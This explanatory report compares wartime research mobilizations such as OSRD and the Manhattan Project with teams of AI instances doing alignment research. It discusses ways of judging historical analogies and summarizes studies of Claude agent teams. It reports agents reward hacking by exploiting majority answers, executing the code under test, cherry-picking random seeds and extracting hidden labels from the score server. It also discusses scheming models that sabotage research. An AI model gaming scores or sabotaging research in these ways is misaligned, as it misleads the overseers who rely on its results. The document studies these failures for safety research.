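# Where historical surges in research labor fail as analogies for AI research labor

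## What is a surge in research labor, and why is it used as a precedent for AI?

A surge in research labor is a rapid, large increase in the number of people, or running copies of an AI system, working on a set of research problems. The best-known surges came in emergencies, when governments moved scientists off their ordinary work and paid for laboratories and assistants on a larger scale than they ever had in peacetime. The American mobilization of science in the Second World War is the usual reference point.

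People who work on AI safety now propose another kind of surge, in which AI systems do much of the safety research. Some expect it to avoid the hiring and teaching problems that slowed earlier efforts, because a developer can copy AI labor at will. Others expect the difficulty to move elsewhere, such as to checking results, or to get worse. Wartime experience can help settle that disagreement only to the extent that AI labor resembles that of wartime recruits.

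### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

Before World War II, the US government paid for little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. On June 12, 1940, Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, took President Roosevelt a short proposal to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt agreed, and the National Defense Research Committee was established fifteen days later. It had eight members and no other staff. In June 1941, Roosevelt made it part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also took on military medicine and the engineering needed to turn laboratory results into usable devices.

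*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that OSRD's budget rose from $6.2 million in fiscal year 1940–41 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million the year after, a twenty-three-fold increase in two years. By the middle of 1946, the agency had spent over $536 million (more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars) through more than 2,500 contracts. Its own staff peaked at about 1,500, of whom 850 were full-time paid employees.

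Very few of the 1,500 did research for OSRD, because the committee had decided at the outset to contract the work out to universities and companies. OSRD directed the work of tens of thousands of scientists around the country, nearly all of them employed by other organizations. By October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, OSRD projects had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, going by a standard directory of American scientists. The surge therefore came largely from redirecting scientists who were already trained.

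It had to find them first. In the summer of 1940 the committee surveyed universities about their facilities, staff and current research, and the resulting list became so useful that people in the agency called it "the Bible." After that, a weapons project usually went through the same few steps:

- A specialist section, often prompted by military officers, drafted a proposal with a plan of action, possible contractors, a cost and a duration.
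- The committee voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision.
- The contractor started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract.
- The contract itself ran for a short period, perhaps six months, and both sides understood that OSRD would extend it if the work went well.

The contracts stated an objective in general terms and left the method to the researchers. In medical research, laboratories instead submitted their own proposals, and committees of outside specialists graded them.

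OSRD chose contractors for speed and quality, and preferred institutions that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment, so ten states received about 90 percent of the money. Several companies refused to sign until the agency offered them first rights to patent their inventions. Divisions fought over projects, and the shortage of scientists caused constant friction with other agencies. An office inside OSRD spent part of its time securing draft deferments so that the Army would not conscript the staff.

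By the end, the program had produced nearly 8,000 inventions and over 10,000 technical reports, and OSRD had sent some of its scientists to the front to help test and use the devices. Most historians consider it a success. But much of the detail comes from people who ran the agency, and Gross and Sampat warn that those writers had their own policy aims when they wrote its history.

### The Radiation Laboratory and the Manhattan Project

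OSRD's largest laboratory is an example of the same growth within a single organization. In the fall of 1940 a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, a device that made powerful short-wave radar practical. The committee decided to build a radar laboratory around it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. About 20 scientists started work on November 10, 1940, and the laboratory operated for several months without a final contract. By January they were testing radar sets on MIT's roofs, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes.

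At its peak the laboratory employed about 4,000 people (Gross and Sampat write "over 4,000" in one place and "nearly 4,000" in another). Most of the recruits were physicists and electrical engineers. They came from industry as well as universities, and ranged from professors to students. When someone suggested that the laboratory had become too large to run efficiently and that other universities should take over parts of it, the committee refused. It judged that radar work was too interconnected to divide, and that splitting it would make both coordination and secrecy harder. It later moved the group working on jamming enemy radar, whose aims and security needs were different, to Harvard. The Harvard laboratory grew to roughly 800 people.

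The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, is more famous but much easier to misuse as an example, because counting its peak workforce of about 125,000 as research labor overstates that labor many times over. The project grew out of about 100 OSRD research contracts worth $19 million in total. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how scientists moved into a supporting role once an Army officer had overall command of what was by then a construction enterprise. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to put the peak workforce at 125,310 contractor employees in mid-1944, about 22 months after the effort began in earnest. Roughly two-thirds of them were building the plants, and most of the rest were running them. He estimates that Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had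 "a couple thousand people at most," and further groups of scientists worked at Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley. The personnel history compiled after the war by the Manhattan District, the Army body in charge, likewise reports that most workers were in construction or plant operation, while chemists, physicists and laboratory technicians were far fewer but just as hard to find.

### AI instances and alignment research

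Once trained, a current AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to input. The weights are stored in files, which a computer can copy like any others. An AI instance is one running copy of the model. It has the same weights as every other copy, but its own task and its own context, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier results it is working from.

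Starting another instance of a trained model takes no more training. An operator loads the weights onto another set of processors, or sends another job to processors that already hold them, and supplies the instructions. Running the instance uses computing time. Two instances with the same instructions start with the same abilities and habits, and they diverge only because text generation is partly random and because each goes on to do different things. Instances don't share what they find unless a person or a program passes it along.

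Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Some of it resembles laboratory science. For instance, a researcher might change how a model learns and measure whether it deceives people less often. Other work is closer to philosophy or forecasting, such as working out what could go wrong with a system that nobody has built yet. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction. Small teams of these agents have already worked on real alignment problems.

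### The plan to automate alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sets out the case for using AI labor in this way. He starts with a race between two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up the building of more capable ones. In the other, people use AI systems to get better at handling AI safely. If the first loop runs on fast, plentiful AI labor while the second depends on slow, scarce human researchers, the safety work will probably come too late, unless very little of it is needed or developers hold back.

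Carlsmith's preferred remedy is to align AI systems one generation at a time. People first build a system that can do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and find adequate grounds for thinking that it does so safely. Carlsmith calls this system an "alignment MVP," a term from the AI researcher Jan Leike, who adapted it from the software industry's "minimum viable product." Many copies of the system then work on aligning a more capable successor. If that work is sound, the successor can help align the next generation, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability.

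Carlsmith argues that first building a safe AI researcher of merely human ability, then using it to help build a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), could be easier than having people solve the whole problem themselves. Anyone able to build a safe superintelligence could also build the safe researcher, so the first step is no harder than the whole problem. And people who could never align a superintelligence alone might still manage that first step. The argument depends on the first step being much smaller than the whole problem. Carlsmith thinks it is, and grants that others dispute it.

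He also lists ways for the plan to fail:

- People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, above all where no experiment or proof can decide the matter.
- The systems may be scheming, which is to say working secretly against the people in charge of them, and may sabotage their research or hold back their best work.
- Developers may simply not give the effort enough time, computing power or staff.

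For the first of these, he proposes that automated researchers begin with experimental alignment research, which people are fairly good at judging, and devote a large share of their effort to better methods for judging the rest. Humans can supervise throughout, and an alignment MVP, as he uses the term, does not mean that people have handed the research over to machines.

### Why planners look to history

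Few people in alignment research have managed a large workforce, because the field has never had one. In the early 2020s, at most a few hundred people worked on technical AI safety full-time. Carlsmith describes the field as young and short of experts who could give feedback on an AI system's attempts. It already has trouble absorbing human newcomers. *Industrializing a small field*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong in August 2026, links to a diagnosis by Boyd Kane that fellowship programs turn away more than 95 percent of qualified applicants because the supply of mentors does not grow with demand. The field may soon have to direct far more labor than it ever has, and the closest experience it can draw on is historical.

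The essay argues that funders of AI safety should stop waiting for applications and, as Bush did, go to senior scientists in neighboring fields, ask what they would need in order to switch, and bring over whole research groups. The wartime parallel is fairly direct here because the advice is about recruiting people. Other writers have asked similar questions about AI labor. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* supposes that weaker AI systems can help align stronger ones, then asks whether a company could carry out such a plan, including whether it could hire many people without becoming bloated and hard to steer, and whether its employees would actually follow the safety procedures.

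Gross and Sampat (2022) recount in *Crisis Innovation* that advocates of the Apollo program, the War on Cancer and large climate research programs all invoked the Manhattan Project, and that the US government explicitly modeled its COVID-19 vaccine program on it. They think the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) is often the better comparison, because it pursued dozens of urgent problems at once for many different users, while the Manhattan Project had a single product and a single customer. Alignment research is also a collection of problems, which is a reason to prefer the OSRD comparison here too. However, OSRD spread its contracts over universities and firms, while safety research increasingly happens inside AI companies and non-profits, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The companies that hold the weights of the strongest models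 would also be the ones to start copies of them.

Those copies differ from the scientists Bush recruited in five ways. A developer can add a thousand instances as soon as it has the processors to run them. Each new instance starts with everything the model learned in training, so it needs no schooling, though it may still need onboarding, the time and attention a newcomer takes up before becoming useful on a particular project. Instances of one model tend to make correlated errors, meaning that they get the same questions wrong. Wartime laboratories came to trust their staff through careers, personal acquaintance and background checks, which employers of AI instances cannot rely on. Instances can also produce experiments and reports faster than people can read them.

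## How can one tell whether a historical analogy transfers?

Any two situations differ in countless ways, and most of the differences don't affect whether a particular lesson transfers. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* quotes the historian David Hackett Fischer's remark that a "perfect analogy" is a contradiction in terms. One can therefore conclude little from the five differences between wartime scientists and AI instances without knowing which lessons depend on them. Philosophers, psychologists and historians have developed methods that help with this.

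### Listing likenesses and differences

An argument by analogy has a source, the case people already know about, and a target, the case they want to understand. Because the two are alike in certain ways, a further feature of the source plausibly belongs to the target too. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned that since other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, living things might inhabit them. In this report, the source is a wartime research program and the target is a workforce of AI instances.

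The philosopher Mary Hesse analyzed such arguments in a 1966 book, using terms that came largely from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* defines them roughly as follows:

- The positive analogy is everything known to be true of both source and target.
- The negative analogy is everything known to be true of only one of them.
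- The neutral analogy is whatever people know about the source but have not yet established or ruled out for the target.

For OSRD and AI research, the positive analogy includes urgency and a long list of separate problems. The negative analogy includes schooling, which each OSRD scientist had to go through separately. Any lesson someone hopes to carry over starts out in the neutral analogy. For example, OSRD needed a central office to divide up the problems, but a thousand AI instances may or may not need one.

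Counting likenesses and differences doesn't show how good an analogy is, because many likenesses are irrelevant. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same color as" follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as" does among line segments. Swans of the same color tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that line segments of equal length do too.

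Hesse therefore also required that the known similarities have a causal connection to the feature someone wants to infer, and that nothing essential to that connection be missing from the target. Physicists once made good use of an analogy between heat and a flowing fluid, but on Hesse's account it stopped being acceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

Her causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He was right, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points. But he also proposed an experiment to test his guess, and a lesson about running a large institution is harder to test by experiment.

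### Relations and mechanisms

In her influential paper *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner distinguished the attributes of things, such as being yellow, from relations between things, such as one revolving around another. She argued that people making an analogy carry over the relations and drop most of the attributes. For example, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else, whether or not both are cylinders.

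Gentner's "systematicity principle" holds that when people draw an analogy, they prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. For example, when people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets, because mass is connected to attraction, distance and orbit. They ignore the fact that the sun is hotter, because temperature is not part of that system.

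By this standard, comparing a radar laboratory with a software company can be useful even though they look nothing alike, because in both, newcomers may take up the time of experienced staff. The Manhattan Project and an AI company can share large budgets, secrecy and famous scientists without sharing any relation that would support a lesson.

A close match of relations can still mislead. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was, because ancient Mars was warmer. But ancient Mars was probably more suitable for life, since freezing temperatures make life harder to sustain. Someone using the analogy has to know whether each shared factor helps or hinders the result.

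The philosopher Paul Bartha starts from that knowledge. He sets two requirements:

- **Prior association:** the person making the argument must state how the known likenesses are connected, within the source, to the feature they want to infer.
- **Potential for generalization:** there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would break it.

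Bartha's simplest example comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. To judge whether the cube likewise has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, one should first look at why the result holds for rectangles. If the sides are *x* and *y*, the perimeter fixes *x* + *y*. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so *xy* ≤ ((*x* + *y*)/2)², with equality only when *x* = *y*.

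That proof uses a fixed sum, a product to maximize and an inequality connecting them, and the box problem has all three. Fixing the surface area fixes the sum of the face areas *xy*, *yz* and *zx*, and their product is the square of the volume. The three-number version of the inequality gives (*xy*)(*yz*)(*zx*) ≤ ((*xy* + *yz* + *zx*)/3)³, with equality only for a cube. The proof doesn't depend on the many other ways rectangles and boxes differ.

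Historical lessons come without proofs, and they usually depend on a causal mechanism that people only partly understand. John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each sound analogy rests on a particular fact, which people should investigate directly. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon and inferred that there were mountains, relying on the fact that light and shadow behave the same way on the moon as on Earth.

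The encyclopedia objects that Norton's theory offers little guidance when nobody knows what the underlying fact is, which is true of many analogies. This is less of a problem for research labor, because the relevant facts are about how workers learn, communicate and make mistakes, and researchers can study these in both people and AI instances.

### How people pick their precedents

People in charge of large decisions rarely reason this carefully. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong uses interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study how the United States decided to intervene in Vietnam. He argues that three analogies, to Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, can account for the American choices. Officials used these cases to think as well as to justify decisions they had already made, and Khong draws on cognitive psychology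 to explain why policymakers often use analogies poorly. *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) applies his account to the Obama administration's use of Vietnam as an analogy for Afghanistan, and quotes his description of leaders choosing analogies by "superficial similarities."

Experiments suggest the same. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes a study in which people had to make a persuasive case using an analogy. The researchers wrote scenarios with the same underlying structure as films the participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and varied how much the scenarios resembled the films on the surface. When the resemblance was strong, 70 percent of participants drew on the film, compared with 30 percent when it was weak. Experts are better at recalling cases that share only structure with the one in front of them, but only in subjects they know well, and few people are expert in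 both AI and the administration of wartime science.

The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a procedure for comparing a precedent with the present in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, which *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes. Decision-makers list what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone brings up a precedent, they list its similarities to the present and its differences from it. May advised further discussion if they could not find at least three of each. They can also ask what new evidence would change a presumption.

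The main success story cited is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers examined a comparison between an American air strike on Cuba and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy against a sudden strike. The advisers dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade as less instructive. Donato grants that it would be simplistic to credit the use of history with defusing the crisis.

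The lists slow people down, as intended, but they don't show which entries matter. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* observes that drawing an analogy means deciding that the determining factors are the same and the differences unimportant. Someone who compares Ukraine to Munich, for instance, has decided it doesn't matter that Russia has nuclear weapons and Nazi Germany didn't. Bartha requires a stated connection, so people have to defend such decisions.

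### Choosing a reference class

In another approach, reference class forecasting, a planner predicts how a project will turn out from the results of a group of similar past projects rather than from a single precedent. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, calls this taking an "outside view," as opposed to the inside view that planners usually take of their own project. The method grew out of research on inaccurate demand forecasts for public works, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005.

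Reference class forecasting is difficult because every project belongs to many groups, and the forecast depends on which one the planner picks. Eight2Late's *The reference class problem and its implications for project management* (2010) traces this problem to the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argues that it affects every major interpretation of probability. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who says that no single class is the right one and advises forecasters to pick several. If the classes agree, the forecast is probably about right, but if they disagree, he says forecasters need to think harder.

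A surge of AI research labor could be compared to wartime science programs, fast-growing companies, or the automation of skilled work. These comparisons would lead to quite different estimates of how much effort coordination takes and how soon results arrive. The workers in every past research surge were people, so averaging over more surges can't show what happens when an operator copies the workers.

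### Where the OSRD model applies

Gross and Sampat provide a good example of testing a precedent carefully. They set OSRD beside the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, and then beside two modern problems, climate change and COVID-19. Their comparison comes to this:

| | OSRD | Apollo and Manhattan | Climate change | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specific technology as the goal? | No | Yes | No | No |
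| Who uses the results? | Many users within the military | One concentrated customer | Many different users | Many different users |
| Is coordination with other agencies or countries valuable? | Yes | Not much | Yes | Yes |
| Must users change their practices? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large private role in deployment? | No | No | Yes | In some areas |
| Existing equipment to replace or upgrade | Little | Little | A great deal | Little |

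Gross and Sampat conclude that the OSRD model fits best in an acute crisis that raises many research problems at once, and COVID-19 comes closest. The American vaccine program resembled wartime fission research in that both developed several candidates at once and began building factories before anyone knew which would work. But as they point out in a later summary, there was no equivalent program for tests, treatments or contact tracing, and no central body to sort good evidence from bad.

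Several features of OSRD could help in such a crisis. It worked with users to choose problems, coordinated separate research efforts so that they neither bunched together nor left gaps, and planned for production early. Gross and Sampat also think a new agency may move faster than an established one.

They attach conditions to most of this. OSRD ran several approaches at once when the solution was very uncertain and time was short. In May 1942, for example, it was backing five methods of making material for an atomic bomb. For radar, where the underlying science was more advanced, it mostly improved one line of work step by step. It kept most radar research in one place but spread the search for malaria drugs over many institutions, because testing thousands of compounds is easy to divide. Coordination helped when one group's results were useful to another. They write that it may be unproductive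 or even harmful in other settings, especially when managers have little time.

Climate change fits the model even less well. Private firms and individuals would have to adopt much of the new technology, and many of them would have to replace equipment they already own. The effort would also need much more international cooperation than the wartime Allies managed. Gross and Sampat add that research capacity is now far more widespread than in 1940. Bush himself warned against carrying wartime methods into peacetime, although he also had political reasons for wanting the government to leave scientists alone.

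This comparison is more useful than counting similarities because each row of the table has a causal reason behind it. For example, people who own expensive equipment have reason to put off replacing it. But all six rows describe the problem and the people who will use the solution, not the researchers. Cases between 1940 and COVID-19 gave little need for a row about researchers, since humans did the research in every case.

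### A four-step test

To judge whether a lesson carries over to AI labor, one can add the missing row and apply Bartha's requirements to it:

1. State the lesson as advice that someone could follow.
2. Name the mechanism that made it true in the past.
3. Name the fact about human workers that the mechanism needed.
4. Ask whether that fact holds for AI instances.

Naming the mechanism supplies Bartha's prior association, and the last two steps check for a critical difference. Some lessons pass easily because their mechanism has little to do with the workers. For example, OSRD's practice of choosing problems together with the military worked because the military knew what it needed, which doesn't depend on who or what does the research.

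One example is the advice to add people to a project early because late additions slow it down. Software engineers know a version of this as Brooks's law. A newcomer doesn't know the project, so someone who does must stop work to explain it, and each additional person is one more to keep informed. Late in a project, there is more to explain and less time for the newcomer's work to make up for the lost time.

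The part about explaining depends on three facts about human workers: they arrive without knowing the project, they learn much of it from colleagues, and each has to learn it separately.

The first of these generally holds for AI instances too, because a model's weights usually date from before the project and contain nothing about last week's failed experiment. The second holds only in part. An instance can read the project's files without interrupting anyone, but the files leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled people have never written down. The third, that briefing more newcomers takes more staff time, fails. Suppose a proper briefing takes forty hours of an experienced researcher's time. Briefing ten people one at a time takes four hundred hours, but a briefing written for one AI instance can be given to ten or a thousand without taking more staff time.

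Keeping everyone informed is necessary for a different reason, which is that workers don't automatically know what their colleagues have found. This is equally true of AI instances, although a program can pass messages among them much faster than people can hold meetings.

So the advice loses much of its support, and the rest depends on how much of a project's knowledge is unwritten and how closely its tasks depend on one another. Both vary by project, and experiments can measure them. A planner might still have another reason to start early, such as a long wait for processors. When a lesson fails the test, the historical case is no longer a reason to believe it, but the opposite advice still needs its own evidence.

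The test also starts from lessons people have already learned, so it can't reveal problems that human workforces never had. Those problems belong to the other half of Hesse's negative analogy, the features that only the target has. Finding them requires directly observing AI instances at work.

### Famous successes as a biased sample

All of this assumes that the historical lessons are true. People who draw on past research surges nearly always pick the same few, which they remember because those surges succeeded. If failed programs also had generous budgets, brilliant staff and a sense of emergency, those features don't explain the successes.

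Martin and Halina also argue, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, that people who cite the Manhattan Project or Apollo are trying to borrow the authority of a success. They point out that most of the necessary physics was done before the Manhattan Project began, that its goal was unusually clear, and that refugees from Europe had brought an exceptional number of experts to the United States. Germany also had brilliant physicists working on a bomb, but came nowhere near building one. Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI in general to the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal amid disputes over who should control it, and they suggest that people seldom make this comparison because it is dull.

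A lesson with a stated mechanism doesn't have to depend on the success of the program it came from, because researchers can check the mechanism elsewhere. For example, they can study whether newcomers take up their colleagues' time in ordinary projects, including forgotten failures.

Famous programs also include failures. OSRD's medical committee ran two wartime penicillin programs, one to grow it from mold and one to synthesize it. The mold program succeeded, and monthly output rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. The synthesis program brought together nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture, and some of its scientists promised results within months. It made little progress and the government shut it down, so urgency and talent evidently weren't enough. Gross and Sampat describe the mold program as mainly a problem of producing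 a known substance, while the chemists had to work out the molecule's structure before they could make it.

Poor exchange of information with British researchers and a shortage of penicillin for testing also held the chemists back, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause. It still shows that one can look for causes within a celebrated program instead of relying on its reputation.

Checking a mechanism separately, against evidence from ordinary projects, can show that it is real but not how much it contributed to winning the war. That part of the objection remains because OSRD ran only once, and some of the people who recorded what made it work had helped to run it.

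## What happened when teams of AI copies worked on alignment problems?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two studies in 2026 of small teams of Claude instances doing alignment research. In both, people chose the problems, a program scored every attempt, and the agents did nearly everything in between. The agents outscored human researchers at low cost. They also tended to settle on the same few ideas, and some cheated.

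### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The aim is to train a capable model using labels from a less capable one, which gets many of them wrong. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

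The teacher and the student were small open models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered," or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 percent of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that gets 70 percent right has a PGR of 0.5.

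Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then the agents started, each with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could train models. Each agent could also post findings to a shared forum, upload code for the others to reuse, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the sandboxes. They prescribed no steps, because agents in earlier trials had done worse with a fixed routine of proposing, planning, coding and testing. Without that routine, agents would run a small experiment first and move to full training only if the idea's main assumption held.

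Within five days and 800 agent-hours, the team reached a PGR of 0.97, so the student did almost as well with a poor teacher as with correct labels. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

This doesn't mean that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour, because two people can't work more than 336 hours in a week, and the two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Most of the agents' ideas were simple and intuitive, but Wen and colleagues call a few of them alien. One of these, with a PGR of 0.75, was to train the student on only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the way it already grouped similar examples.

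### Teams with and without assigned directions

The agents that reached 0.97 each had a different, deliberately vague starting point, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). For example, the researchers suggested that one agent use tools for examining a model's internals and that another consider giving some training examples more weight.

Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without assigned directions. They sorted every idea into one of eleven families and tracked how evenly the agents spread across them. The directed agents stayed spread out, but the undirected ones soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The undirected team progressed more slowly than the directed team and finished with a lower score, though still almost triple the human score.

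Instances of one model lack the different educations and habits that human recruits bring to a project, but assigning them different research directions is an easy way to make up for that.

Agents did much worse with more detailed assignments. In earlier trials, the researchers gave them specific research ideas from a large pool that Claude had written in advance. The pool leaned heavily toward a few approaches, including self-training again. Many ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents that had committed to one spent computing time on it that they would otherwise have used elsewhere.

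### Cheating and transfer in the April study

The agents sometimes reward hacked, meaning they raised the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it had the student pick that answer and ignore the teacher. On coding problems, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the program instead. Others repeated the same training with different random starting values and kept the run that happened to score highest, or used the server's replies to work out some of the hidden labels.

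None of the researchers had predicted any of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very tight, around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, and used the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game than math or coding.

Even without cheating, a team that can check its score as often as it likes tends to find methods that suit one particular test. So Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' chat methods on the other tasks, adjusting only their settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, where the best human-tuned method got about half as much. The second reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

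Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they asked the model for its preferences too crudely, and haven't ruled out that a better attempt would work. The agents' best method may never have had a production trial. Anthropic says it tested their most effective method, but the technical report calls the tested method one of the top-performing ones and gives it a PGR of 0.78, well below the best.

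### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, moved on to faults that deployed AI systems actually show, such as deceiving users or giving in to their mistaken beliefs. They picked ten faults that existing tests can measure, and for each one a small open model with plenty of room to improve. A team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, stopping early if scores leveled off. Each agent repeated the same cycle:

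1. It read a survey of earlier research, which four other agents had compiled, and the results the team had posted so far.
2. It chose a method and described it in a short paper, before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring agent read the code and rejected any method that broke the rules. Agents couldn't train the target model on test questions or on a stronger model's answers.
4. The target model trained for about 30 minutes on one processor.
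5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result went on the team's forum and leaderboard.

Every cycle began as a fresh session, and the agent used a file of notes to see what it had already tried. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all ten faults.

The score combined three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each fault. On each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed:

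share closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The total was the geometric mean of these shares, found by multiplying *n* of them together and taking the *n*th root. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57 percent but the geometric mean is 40 percent. If it fails to improve even one benchmark, the total is zero. A method also failed if the trained model did clearly worse on general knowledge, grade-school math or following instructions.

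The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, as Chen and colleagues report:

| Alignment failure | What the target model did wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wanted | 96% |
| Deception | Stated things it knew to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Followed instructions hidden in the material it was processing | 79% |
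| Jailbreaks | Complied with harmful requests that came in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group shape what it wrote | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims that its source didn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it didn't know | 39% |
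| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

For all ten, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the untrained model in almost every comparison using Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behavior over a conversation and another grades the result.

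Using several benchmarks at once seems to have been important for this. When a team optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best training method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2 percent of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 12 percent on another.

The highest leaderboard scores may also matter less than they appear to. On the Petri audit's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, the winning method for deception scored 5.7 and a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4. For prompt injection, the winning method scored 2.1 and one from the middle scored 2.5. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each fault, and they offer several explanations for these results, including limits on how safe such small models can become.

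Chen and colleagues found that all ten winning methods also made instruction-following worse, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five cases. Each method still passed because the test had too few questions to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had published on at least one of the ten faults and could spend up to eight hours per idea. The researchers implemented the ideas and scored them as they had scored the agents' methods. Agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the people earned $150.

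The human ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On three of them, the human ideas were easy to beat because none both passed the ability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. The geometric mean penalizes first attempts heavily, because failing to improve on one benchmark reduces the total to zero. Stronger researchers, with more time and more at stake, might also have had better ideas.

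According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs, while the average human idea closed 20 percent. The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, and both had the same central idea, which was to train the model to give the same answers under pressure as it gives without pressure.

The researchers think the result supports a division of labor in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They also gave agents a human idea to start from in thirty runs. These did about as well as thirty runs without one, so the agents didn't seem to need that kind of guidance on these problems.

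### Convergence on one method

Within each problem, the agents mostly tried versions of one technique. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the published literature, since each team favored the technique that dominated earlier work on its problem. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, though, the agents switched to preference optimization partway through, once it started scoring better.

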